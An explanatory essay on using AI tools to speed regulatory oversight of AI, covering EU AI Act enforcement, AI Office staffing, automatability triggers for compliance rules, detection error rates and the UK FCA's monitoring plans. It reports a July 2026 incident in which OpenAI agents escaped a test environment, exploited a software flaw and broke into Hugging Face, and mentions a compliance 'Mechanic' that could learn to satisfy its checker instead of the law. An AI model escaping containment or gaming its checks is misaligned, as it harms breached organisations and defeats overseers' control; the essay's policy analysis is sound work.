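# Using AI to speed up regulatory oversight and legal correction

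## Why the law is slow to correct AI systems

The law mostly corrects harmful products after the fact. Someone notices the harm, an authority investigates, and an order, a fine or a new rule follows. This process is too slow for AI systems. Developers, the companies that build AI models, release new versions every few months and adjust them in between, while an official inquiry can take months and a new statute can take years. Some lawyers, regulators and researchers propose to narrow the gap by using AI systems for part of the work of oversight. These tools might let the law correct AI before its behaviour becomes entrenched, but they might also make an overseer (a regulator, auditor, court or outside investigator) dependent on the companies it has to check.

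### From harm to remedy

The correction process is the series of steps from a harmful AI behaviour to its remedy. The correction time is the calendar time from the first harmful behaviour until a remedy takes effect. At some steps the people in charge lack information or staff, and at others they lack legal authority or need a political decision. Software can supply only some of what is missing.

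| Step | Who acts | What they mostly wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, a victim, a user or a researcher | Information: logs, test results, visible harm |
| Notification | The developer or the victim | Certainty about the facts, and often a legal duty to report |
| Triage (sorting reports by urgency and seriousness) | The regulator's staff | Staff time |
| Investigation | The regulator and outside experts | Documents and model access from the developer; staff time |
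| Decision | Senior officials or a court | Legal authority, and the developer's reply |
| Enforcement | The regulator, the courts, and the developer that has to change its system | Legal authority, appeals, engineering work |
| Change of rule, where needed | Ministers and legislators | A political decision |

A case from July 2026 involved most of these steps. Agents running on OpenAI models got out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026. Until then, everything depended on information that the two companies held. The authorities were notified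 haphazardly. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog."

The European Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models, but in July it could not yet have compelled anyone to answer. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Act delayed the power to enforce them by a year, until 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's guidance. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned the safety and security of models and their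 monitoring after release, but the Commission did not publicly name the recipients or tie the requests to the break-in.

In late November it was still collecting basic facts. It wanted OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, whose models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, to say how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. This account comes from *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes.

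Even complete answers would leave a legal problem. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the break-in, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the Commission established a breach, it could order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it refused. Narrowing the exemption would require an amendment, and in September the Commission's leadership had not yet decided whether it wanted stricter regulation at all, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

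Amendments are slow even when they make compliance easier. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of changes to the EU AI Act, dates from 19 November 2025 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, eight months later. Its most significant effect was postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the rules were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

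OpenAI itself moved to contain its agents once it had identified them, so they were not left unchecked in the meantime. The slow part of the process is the part that does not depend on the developer's willingness to act.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Legal scholars call the law's tendency to lag behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote about it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a volume he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He attributed it to a combination of two causes. Legislators write statutes for current technology as if it would not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising what they wrote.

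The AI Act is at best mixed evidence for this account. Drafting began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the final law covers general-purpose models and requires their developers to address large-scale risks, including loss of control over a model. The drafters do not seem to have provided for a loss of control that causes damage during a test.

The speed gap is the difference between how fast AI systems change or spread and how fast the correction process can respond. The AI side can be roughly measured. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of software task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. Lawfare cites METR's older estimate that this length doubles every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later readings, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, come to about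 four months. These figures capture only part of the gap, because a more capable system is not necessarily more harmful and there is no comparable index for how quickly a bad behaviour spreads. The New York Times reporters, judging from more than 20 interviews rather than from measurements, called the distance between AI and policymaking one of the widest ever.

Writing the rules earlier does not get around the problem because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology, users have arranged their work around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

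Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve it. He advised decision-makers to keep their choices easy to reverse and to search actively for signs of error. Advocates of AI-assisted oversight are after something similar: they hope to learn of harm sooner and to act while change is still cheap. Written as an inequality, a remedy comes in time only if

correction time < time until the behaviour becomes entrenched.

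AI tools might reduce the left side. The right side is largely guesswork. It surely differs between, say, a chatbot's tone, which a developer can change with an update, and a scoring method that hundreds of banks have built into their procedures.

The extreme case is value lock-in, in which the values or behaviour of early AI systems have become too entrenched to change. It could happen in several ways. Developers use the output of existing models to train new ones, so a bias could pass from one generation to the next. Companies and public bodies adapt their routines to the way a model behaves. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies that no regulator can recall. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. However, developers replace their leading models several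 times a year and change how the models behave when they do, which suggests that this behaviour is not entrenched. Value lock-in is a concern about the future, and nobody has established that it is happening or will happen.

### How many people do the checking

Some of the delay arises because few people do the work. In the EU, the AI Office's safety unit, known internally as A3, oversees the most capable models. The Next Web reported that the unit has 36 people, and the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, reported 37. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figures of 38 for the safety unit, 34 for the unit on regulation and compliance, and 145 for the whole Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units combined, one fewer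 than the official's figures imply. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", which could describe either unit.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure before August 2026. She told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some people may have left afterwards, or she may have counted differently, but either way the unit had roughly 40 people that summer.

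A second figure of 38 has caused more confusion. On the eve of enforcement, AP reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". The number matches one in the Omnibus proposal, in which the European Commission estimated that it needed 53 full-time posts and could fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to add. Those posts were for new tasks, chiefly supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model and AI inside very large online platforms. At the end of July the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares noted, so the unit did not double in August.

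Hiring has also been hard. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal, and the Commission struggles to match the salaries industry offers good researchers. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but the Commission did not announce an appointee, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, until July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is an advocate's estimate, but even half that number would be double the present safety unit.

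The AI Office also has a growing number of submissions to read. When it gained its new powers, it opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A panel of 60 independent experts gives the staff scientific advice but does not replace case handlers.

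This shortage is probably the best practical argument for AI tools in oversight. Software that reads and sorts documents could save a team of 38 a good deal of time. The Next Web also describes the trouble that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had in getting access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Such software would have done little about that, because the Office was waiting for a company's permission.

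### Acting before the law changes

Nikhil Rathi, who heads the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wrote in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), a speech for an industry conference in June, that legislation "will never keep up". His example was buy-now-pay-later credit, which lets shoppers split a purchase into instalments and took about six years to come under FCA regulation. But the FCA "did not wait six years to intervene", he added. In February 2022, for instance, it used general consumer law to get four lenders to change unfair or unclear contract terms.

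The example supports his remark about legislation, but it also complicates the case for AI tools. Much of the six years was spent on government consultations and postponements, and it isn't clear that faster analysis would have shortened these. The early intervention was possible without AI because a regulator already had broad powers and was ready to use them, so the scope of a regulator's authority may matter as much as the speed of its tools.

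Rathi does want AI at the start of the process, where the FCA is exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. Other proposals would also use AI at later stages. AI systems would do the work companies need to meet their legal duties and show that they have met them. They would write, run or judge tests for auditing other AI models, sort incident reports and help investigators reconstruct events. Some proposals would also have them analyse policy and draft rule changes.

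Two tests apply to each of these uses. The first is whether it shortens the total correction time. A monitor that flags a harm within the hour saves little time if the case then waits a year for a court or a parliament. The second is whether the check remains independent, meaning that its controller, technical components and evidence do not depend on the party under examination. European oversight is already weak on independence, even without AI tools. The AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Several civil-society organisations objected to this in an open letter, which Uuk summarised in November 2026, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, beginning with developers' figures for computing power and their evaluation results.

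## AI that does companies' compliance work

Before a regulator can check a company's compliance, people at the company have to test the model, keep the logs and write the reports. In automated compliance, AI systems do this and any other work a company must do to meet its legal duties and show that it has met them. The legal scholars O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) considered what this could mean for laws about AI itself in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. In a shorter version for Lawfare, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they explain that one of them favours significant regulatory intervention and the other would hold back for now. They agree that cheaper compliance would reduce the trade-off between safety and innovation.

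### Duties that AI could and could not take over

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to improve at compliance as they improve at computer work in general, because many of the duties in proposed AI rules involve only computer work. Some of this work is technical, and agents could run evaluations (standard tests of what a model can do and how it fails), attack a model to find its weaknesses, and watch for safety and security incidents. Much of the rest is office work, such as following changes in the law, turning them into internal procedures, filing transparency reports and telling regulators about incidents.

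Some duties would stay with people. An agent cannot guard a data centre, and some kinds of testing need people by definition because they consist of people inventing attacks on a model. A rule may also require a waiting period, which better software cannot shorten. The paper's example is a six-month "adaptation buffer", during which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced model.

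In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm expects AI to cut compliance costs so far that we should consider "most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". He reviewed the EU AI Act and judged that AI could do at least part of every supposedly burdensome duty in it.

Ohm uses "compliance burden" narrowly, to mean paperwork, office work and due diligence, including work that takes judgement. He leaves out the changes in behaviour or design that a law is meant to bring about. For instance, if a city bans facial recognition, he doesn't count the work the police must do to dismantle their system and find other ways to investigate. He also makes an exception for duties that require people to deal with one another, such as scrutiny by a company's board or consultation with the public, and he expects badly drafted rules to be hard to automate.

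O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining compliance costs to be larger than Ohm does, and they think the timing matters more. Even if compliance will be nearly free one day, a legislature still has to decide whether to impose an expensive rule this year. Ohm replies to readers who doubt that AI is up to the work that if it makes too many mistakes for routine compliance, that is itself a reason to regulate it strictly. This is a fair argument for regulation, but the regulation would be expensive if AI couldn't do the compliance work.

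Bill Marino and Nicholas Lane of the University of Cambridge think the law will need automation whatever it costs. They point out in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) that an AI system may contain dozens of models from different suppliers, that its training data are too large for anyone to read, and that developers change it all the time. A human assessment may therefore be out of date by the time it is finished.

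They propose a loop of two programs. An "Inspector" checks the system against the law and passes any fault it finds to a "Mechanic", which repairs it by filtering data, retraining a model or correcting the documentation. The loop repeats until the system passes. If it never does, the software can pause the system. A regulator or auditor could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic, which would keep the check outside the developer's control.

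This is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane acknowledge what is missing. The Inspector would need complete and up-to-date information about the whole system, and researchers have not solved the problem of verifying what outside suppliers report. The worst error would be to pass a system that breaks the law, because the Mechanic would then repair nothing. (They call this a false positive, but in a test for violations it would be a false negative.) The Mechanic could also learn to satisfy the Inspector instead of the law, a particular danger because Marino and Lane would like repaired systems to go back into use without a person testing them first. Their argument from speed and scale shows that human assessors need software, but not that the software should make the decisions. They acknowledge that grey areas in the law would count against letting it do so.

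### A rule that starts once the tool exists

A company that has to comply with a rule now does not benefit from compliance costs that will fall later. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose automatability triggers, clauses that bring a rule into force only once AI tools can do the compliance work accurately and cheaply enough. In their Lawfare article, they describe this as a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit in advance to a rule that starts when AI has progressed further.

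Their example is an invented American bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain models without authorisation. The bill covers a model if the computing power for its training cost more than $10 million and if it gives enough help in engineering a pathogen to people without advanced training in synthetic biology. Enough help means raising their chance of success by 50%, or cutting their cost by 50%, compared with using the internet alone. Testing for this help currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a large company can manage but a small one perhaps cannot.

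The trigger postpones the bill until several conditions hold:

- The US Secretary of Commerce determines, "in their reasonable discretion", that a suitable automated system exists. Nothing starts without this finding.
- The system can tell whether the bill covers a given model. It does not have to do anything else that the bill might require, such as keeping the weights secure.
- Its false positive rate is at most 1%, so it wrongly flags no more than 1 in 100 of the models that the bill does not cover. Its false negative rate is also at most 1%, so it misses no more than 1 in 100 of those that the bill does cover.
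- Every firm subject to the bill can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per model. That is no more than a thousandth of what the firm spent on computing power for the model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily interpret, so that they can review the result.

The bill takes effect one month after the Secretary's finding. The 1%, the $10,000, the one-month delay and the choice of official are in square brackets in the draft because they are illustrations for a legislature to change.

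Existing laws instead limit costs through computing thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and a Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10<sup>26</sup>. Such thresholds spare small developers but don't limit what developers above them have to pay. A trigger would limit the cost for every firm, at least for the part of the work that the tool does.

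### What a 1% error rate means for 200 models

An error rate of 1% sounds strict, but its effect depends on how rare the dangerous models are. Suppose that developers test 200 models and the bill covers 2 of them. A tool that just meets the standard would on average give these results:

| | Bill covers the model | Bill does not cover it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
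| Tool clears it | 0.02 | 196.02 | 196.04 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

The tool flags about 2 models correctly and 2 wrongly, so half of its flags are wrong. If the bill covered 20 of the 200 models, more than nine in ten flags would be correct. If the bill covered only 2 models and the error rates were 5%, five in six flags would be wrong.

Someone then has to determine which two of the four flagged models the bill covers. The summary can show a reviewer what the tool tested and where to look, but deciding probably requires the expert evaluation that the tool was meant to replace. Evaluating four models this way instead of 200 still saves a lot of expert work. The two developers whose models the tool wrongly flagged, though, have to wait until experts are available.

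Reviewing the flagged models doesn't catch dangerous ones that the tool missed. There is roughly a 2% chance that the tool clears at least one of the two dangerous models. To catch such a mistake, reviewers would also have to test some of the 196 or so models that it cleared. If the tool had missed one model, testing 20 of these at random would have about a 10% chance of including it. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much harm a missed model could do, and it surely is for a model that helps amateurs make pathogens.

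It would also be hard to prove that a tool meets the standard. To be 95% confident that its false negative rate is no higher than 1%, the Secretary would need to see it identify about 300 covered models in a row. If only 2 models in 200 are dangerous, there are not 300 to test it on, and building them for the test would be hazardous. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the related risk that someone could use the finished tool to train a model to engineer pathogens, by rewarding the model whenever the tool rated it as more dangerous.

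### How accurate the tools are

Most published tests of AI compliance tools concern an easier task, reading documents and answering questions about the law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely AI models agree with lawyers about compliance. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some with deliberate violations of the AI Act. Three people with legal training and ten AI models then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human ratings. It scored 0.863 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and it was within one point of the median human rating on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's smaller o3 mini was too lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts higher than the humans did and only 2% lower.

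These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the human experts agreed only moderately among themselves, with a score of 0.651 on a similar scale, and newer models cannot fix that. For one credit-scoring system, one expert gave the lowest rating and the other two gave the highest. If experts differ this much about the right answer, an error rate of 1% has no clear meaning. A trigger would work better for duties with a measurable result than for those that depend on words like "appropriate". Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documents to get a good rating from the model that assesses them.

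*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested legal advice by putting 110 questions about the AI Act to five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems. The best answered about 90% of the questions fully correctly and the weakest about 62%. Only two of the five specialised assistants beat all the general-purpose systems in the overall score, which also counted references, brevity and speed. Users would have trouble judging the answers' accuracy by their tone. When the testers challenged each assistant's first answer and scored the second, the weakest assistant got 62% of the questions right but scored 100% for professional tone.

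Some of the failures are debatable. One question asked whether a system that only organises or deduplicates information for a use on the Act's high-risk list is itself high-risk. The answer key required a clear no. An AI model graded each of the 16 answers three times and failed them in 45 of the 48 gradings, typically because the answer said "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the preference of whoever wrote the key. "Not necessarily" is arguably more accurate, because the Act still treats such a system as high-risk if it profiles people. The answer key also reflects the law as of 1 May 2026. The Digital Omnibus had changed some deadlines by August, so an assistant that matched the key perfectly would by then have been giving outdated ones.

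The free compliance tools that companies can find online mostly don't use AI. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, of which most are questionnaires and only two use AI. The questionnaires' reports often failed to establish whether the user was the provider of a system or only deployed it, which determines the user's duties. Their advice tended to repeat the law instead of naming a next step. Tao and colleagues consider the tools suitable only for early orientation and warn of a "false sense of compliance". The study provides little evidence of how good AI is at this work, but it does show that people readily turn to such tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

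### Legal benefits for firms that use approved tools

If a regulator can identify tools that work, it could reward companies for using them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several versions of this arrangement, which lawyers call a safe harbour. The regulator might inspect these companies less often or less intrusively. In an enforcement case, a company might get a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that the authority would have to prove a breach. The strongest version would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

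They attach conditions to this protection. A firm would have to use the tool properly and would lose its protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. The tool should be hard to manipulate, and regulators would need to be confident that it makes systems safer in practice. There should also be several competing suppliers, so that none can dictate prices.

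A recent dispute shows why the conditions matter. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, of fabricating evidence for its customers' security certificates and sending the customers to auditors who approved everything, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputes this and says its reports resemble one another because they follow standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the customers may face liability for certificates they relied on, as IANS notes. A safe harbour would have protected the customers but made it harder for anyone harmed by their poor security to get compensation.

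The proposed benefits also conflict with each other. A presumption can be rebutted only if someone can find evidence against it, and inspections are one of the main ways to find it. A regulator that inspected tool users less often would therefore be less likely to discover a blind spot in the tool, which every firm using it would share. Keeping some random inspections would help. Conclusive protection against lawsuits seems harder to justify, because it would hold even after a court had seen that the tool was wrong.

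### If the danger arrives before the tool

The main weakness of the trigger is one that its authors concede. If dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools that automate compliance, the rule starts too late. In the example, the starting date is

date the tool meets the standard + time until the Secretary's finding + one month,

and nothing in this sum depends on how dangerous AI has become. A model that meets the bill's definition of dangerous could exist for years without bringing the rule into force. The middle term has no upper limit either. O'Keefe and Frazier admit in their Lawfare article that nothing in the draft forces the Secretary to decide and that an administration opposed to regulation could put the finding off, although a legislature could add a duty to make one.

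Their defence is that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to do great harm. They limit this claim to risks that grow with a model's general abilities, which matters because a model built specially for biology might be dangerous but useless at compliance work. Even if both abilities improve together, a single model is enough to create the danger, whereas a compliance tool has to be accurate, cheap, available to every firm and officially approved.

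Events in summer 2026 give some reason to doubt the defence. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By mid-August, Virgolin and colleagues had finished a test in which even the best assistants gave at least partly wrong answers to about one in ten questions on the AI Act. The comparison is loose, because answering legal questions differs from checking whether a test environment is secure. Still, if a rule on containing agents could take effect only once a tool had a 1% error rate, it might well not have been in force in July.

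A trigger also gives AI developers a reason not to build compliance tools. They are the companies best placed to build them, and they remain unregulated until someone does. O'Keefe and Frazier expect a trigger to encourage development by creating a market for the tools, but that market opens only after a tool exists and the Secretary has approved it. Outside money would probably have to make up for these weak incentives. The paper suggests subsidised computing power and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product before anyone has made it.

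A legislature could also set a date by which the rule takes effect, with or without a tool. O'Keefe and Frazier prefer a trigger to a date because, as they rightly say, AI progress is too uncertain for anyone to pick the correct date. But a backstop date would only have to limit how long the public stays unprotected if the tool is late. Companies might then have to comply at full cost for a while, which the trigger was supposed to prevent, so opponents of regulation might no longer accept the trade.

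### Cheaper or faster

Cheaper compliance does not necessarily speed up correction. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing a high-risk system under the AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. Automation might remove most of that cost, but it would save at most two and a half days in a correction process that takes months or years.

Lower costs can save more time indirectly, because companies can afford to check more often. If a company assesses its system once a year, a fault that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average. With monthly checks the average is about two weeks, and with daily checks it is half a day. At the $10,000 that the sample trigger allows per evaluation, monthly checks would cost $120,000 a year and daily checks $3.65 million, so the price would have to fall much further before a small firm could check every day.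 More frequent checks help only with faults that the checks can detect.

AI may also save time after a problem is detected. Software that logs incidents and drafts reports could have assembled in July the facts that the European Commission was still collecting in November. It is less certain that the Commission would have received them much sooner, because it had no power to demand them in July. If the developer is willing to fix a fault, a tool like Marino and Lane's Mechanic could also shorten the engineering work.

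Steps that involve a regulator's decision, an appeal or an amendment would take as long as before. Cheap compliance could at most make new rules easier to pass, because opponents could no longer object to the cost of paperwork, which is the gain Ohm hopes for. In the months before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, though, a cheap tool for companies would not have been enough, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready either.

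## Regulators' continuous monitoring with AI

A company's daily checks are of little use to a regulator that sees the results once a year. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, describes how financial supervision often works today. Firms interpret their duties, assemble evidence and submit returns. Supervisors then read the material, ask follow-up questions and decide whether to go further. Under continuous monitoring, data would arrive constantly and software would examine it immediately. This approach is most developed in finance, largely because financial firms already send regulators a lot of data in a standard form.

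### From a trade to an alert

Insider dealing, in which someone trades on information that the public doesn't have yet, shows how such monitoring works:

1. Firms report each trade in a fixed format, with the buyer, the seller, the time, the price and the quantity.
2. Software compares the trade with a rule or with a normal pattern. A rule might flag any purchase by a company's director shortly before the company publishes its results. A pattern check might flag an account that usually buys a few hundred shares a month and buys 50,000 on the day before a takeover bid.
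3. The software ranks the alert, for instance by the size of the profit and the history of the account.
4. A supervisor closes the alert, asks the firm for an explanation or opens an investigation.

Rule-based checks catch only the kinds of misconduct that their designers anticipated. Checks for unusual patterns can catch new kinds, but they also flag innocent people, such as someone who has just inherited money. Ordinary statistical software can run both kinds of check and rank the results. AI agents could help follow up on an alert, for example by reading the messages a trader sent that day or drafting the regulator's questions to the firm.

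### What is running and what is planned

The FCA receives over 8 billion transaction reports a year, according to its *Composing the future*. That is about 32 million a day, assuming 250 trading days a year. The FCA calls such reports critical to detecting and investigating market abuse. They are only part of the data it collects, which Rathi put at a billion rows a day.

The FCA wants an AI agent to go through some of this data. Its "market first responder" would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, so that supervisors can focus on more complex work. The National Law Review describes the plan in its account of an October 2026 speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. The FCA was still exploring the idea in June and was developing the agent by October, The Paypers reported.

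The FCA is also building tools to oversee about 60,000 legal and accounting firms, which will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. It currently regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. Spending one day a year on each of these 60,000 firms would require about 270 full-time staff, so some automation seems unavoidable. But law firms don't report trades, so the tools will have to use other evidence.

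The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, already has a narrower tool. Its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool scans data on public-sector tenders for suspicious patterns, which might include supposed rivals taking turns to win. The public bodies that invite the bids can supply this data, so the CMA doesn't have to ask the bidders for it. A suspicious pattern doesn't prove that the bidders colluded, and the CMA describes its technology as a complement to legal and economic analysis.

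| Tool | Purpose | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCA's Handbook API | Gives firms' software access to the FCA's rules | Running since August |
| FCA's data-collection APIs | Would let firms' software send data to the FCA | In development |
| FCA's market first responder | Would supervise about 9,000 small firms | In development |
| FCA's anti-money-laundering tools | Would help to oversee about 60,000 firms from 2028 | In development |
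| FCA's document review | Would use generative AI to read what firms submit | Announced for 2026/27 |
| CMA's bid-rigging detector | Scans public tenders for signs of collusion | Running |
| CMA's consumer-protection agents | Would detect harm to consumers on a large scale | Announced for 2026–27 |

The plan for document review comes from the FCA's work programme, under which people still make the decisions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*.

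The Handbook API is the only new FCA tool in the table that is running. An API lets one program request data from another, and this one lets firms' software fetch the current, machine-readable text of the FCA's rules instead of relying on a copy. That could prevent some of the errors that occur when a compliance assistant works from outdated law. The software still has to interpret the rules, for example to determine what a duty to treat customers fairly requires. The API doesn't monitor anyone, and monitoring depends more on interfaces that send data from firms to the FCA, which are still in development.

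### The Mills Review

The wider plan comes from the Mills Review, published in July 2026. In late 2025, the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. One of the review's seven recommendations was that the FCA consider building an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would support supervisors in everything from authorising firms to enforcement.

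Mills classifies uses of AI by the human's role, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. As operators and collaborators, supervisors would use agents to search, summarise and draft. At the consultant level, the agents would monitor risk indicators, link evidence from different firms and suggest further enquiries. At the approver level, they would prepare information requests and supervisory actions for a supervisor to authorise. Mills would have the FCA stop short of the observer level, where the AI would act by itself within set limits while people watched the outcomes.

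An approver may have less control than the role suggests. A supervisor who has to authorise 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal analysis of four regulatory systems, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a clear risk that people in this position will rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions instead of exercising independent judgement.

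Mills's best argument for this approach concerns harm that no single firm can see. Many firms rely on the same AI models, and an update to one model can change results at all the firms using it at once, by amounts too small for any of them to notice.

Pooling data from many lenders can reveal an increase in errors that no single lender would notice. Suppose 200 lenders use the same model, each handles 1,000 applications a month, and an update raises the share of applications the model wrongly rejects from 2% to 2.3%. Each lender would then see about 23 wrongful rejections a month instead of 20. Chance typically moves that figure by four or five in either direction, so no lender would have reason to suspect a problem. A regulator that pooled all 200,000 applications would see about 4,600 wrongful rejections instead of 4,000. Chance would typically move that total by only about 63, so the increase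 would be unmistakable within a month.

To do this, the regulator has to know which lenders use the model, and the lenders have to count wrongful rejections the same way. Few regulators seem to know even which lenders use a given model. According to press reports, only 24% of the regulators in a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collect data on the use of AI.

UK regulators are among the better informed about financial firms' use of AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in financial services in October 2026. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the firms surveyed and the scope of the questions differed between the two years. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. But the results describe only the firms that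 took part, and a survey every two years is periodic supervision, so the FCA could not rely on it to detect a recent change in a widely used model.

Mills expects technology to be less of an obstacle than the way supervision works. Firms would have to provide better-structured data, and smaller firms might need simpler interfaces and more time. He leaves open whether agents at the FCA and at firms need machine-readable data throughout or could start communicating case by case. The recommendation contains no figures for how accurate the agents would have to be or how much time they would save.

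The FCA said in October that it was embedding six of the seven recommendations, including this one, into its current work. It declined the seventh, which was to create a public financial guidance service. The FCA has therefore committed to building the supervisory model, but most of the tools are still in development.

### How a good detector swamps its staff

As in the example of the 200 AI models, most alerts are false when violations are rare, but a regulator that watches a whole market has far more of them to check. The FCA's transaction reports give a realistic volume for an example. The other numbers are assumptions:

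- The regulator receives 32 million reports a day.
- One report in a million involves market abuse, which makes 32 a day.
- The software misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless reports.
- An analyst needs 15 minutes to check an alert, and so gets through 32 in an eight-hour day.

The software correctly flags about 29 reports a day and wrongly flags about 32,000. Only one alert in 1,100 is genuine, and checking every alert would take 1,000 analysts. A team of 20 could check 640 a day. For that team to check every alert, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.002%.

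Grouping related alerts into cases would help. If each case combined ten alerts and took no longer to check than a single alert, the regulator would still need 100 analysts, five times as many as it has. The regulator could also make the software less sensitive, but then it would miss more abuse.

The team therefore depends on the ranking. If it picked its 640 alerts at random, it would find about one genuine case every two days. If the ranking put 80% of the genuine alerts among the top 640, the team would find 23 of the 32 abusive trades each day. Of the other nine, the software would have missed three, and six would be among the 31,000 alerts that nobody opens. A low rank has the same effect as a false negative, so a regulator should measure the accuracy of both the ranking and the detector.

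AI agents could reduce the pile of alerts by closing some themselves. A-Team Insight's *Insights from the Mills Review for Wholesale Surveillance* gives an example from Shield, a company that sells surveillance software to financial firms. The phrase "Tweak the contract" set off an alert in a conversation about a kitchen renovation. Shield's agent can recognise the context, close the alert and record its reason, and a human reviewer can reopen the case or check a random sample. A language model could plausibly do this, because the surrounding text contains the innocent explanation. However, the example is a single success reported by the vendor, and it doesn't show how often the agent wrongly closes alerts. An agent that closes alerts on its own also goes beyond the approver level, where Mills wants the FCA to stop.

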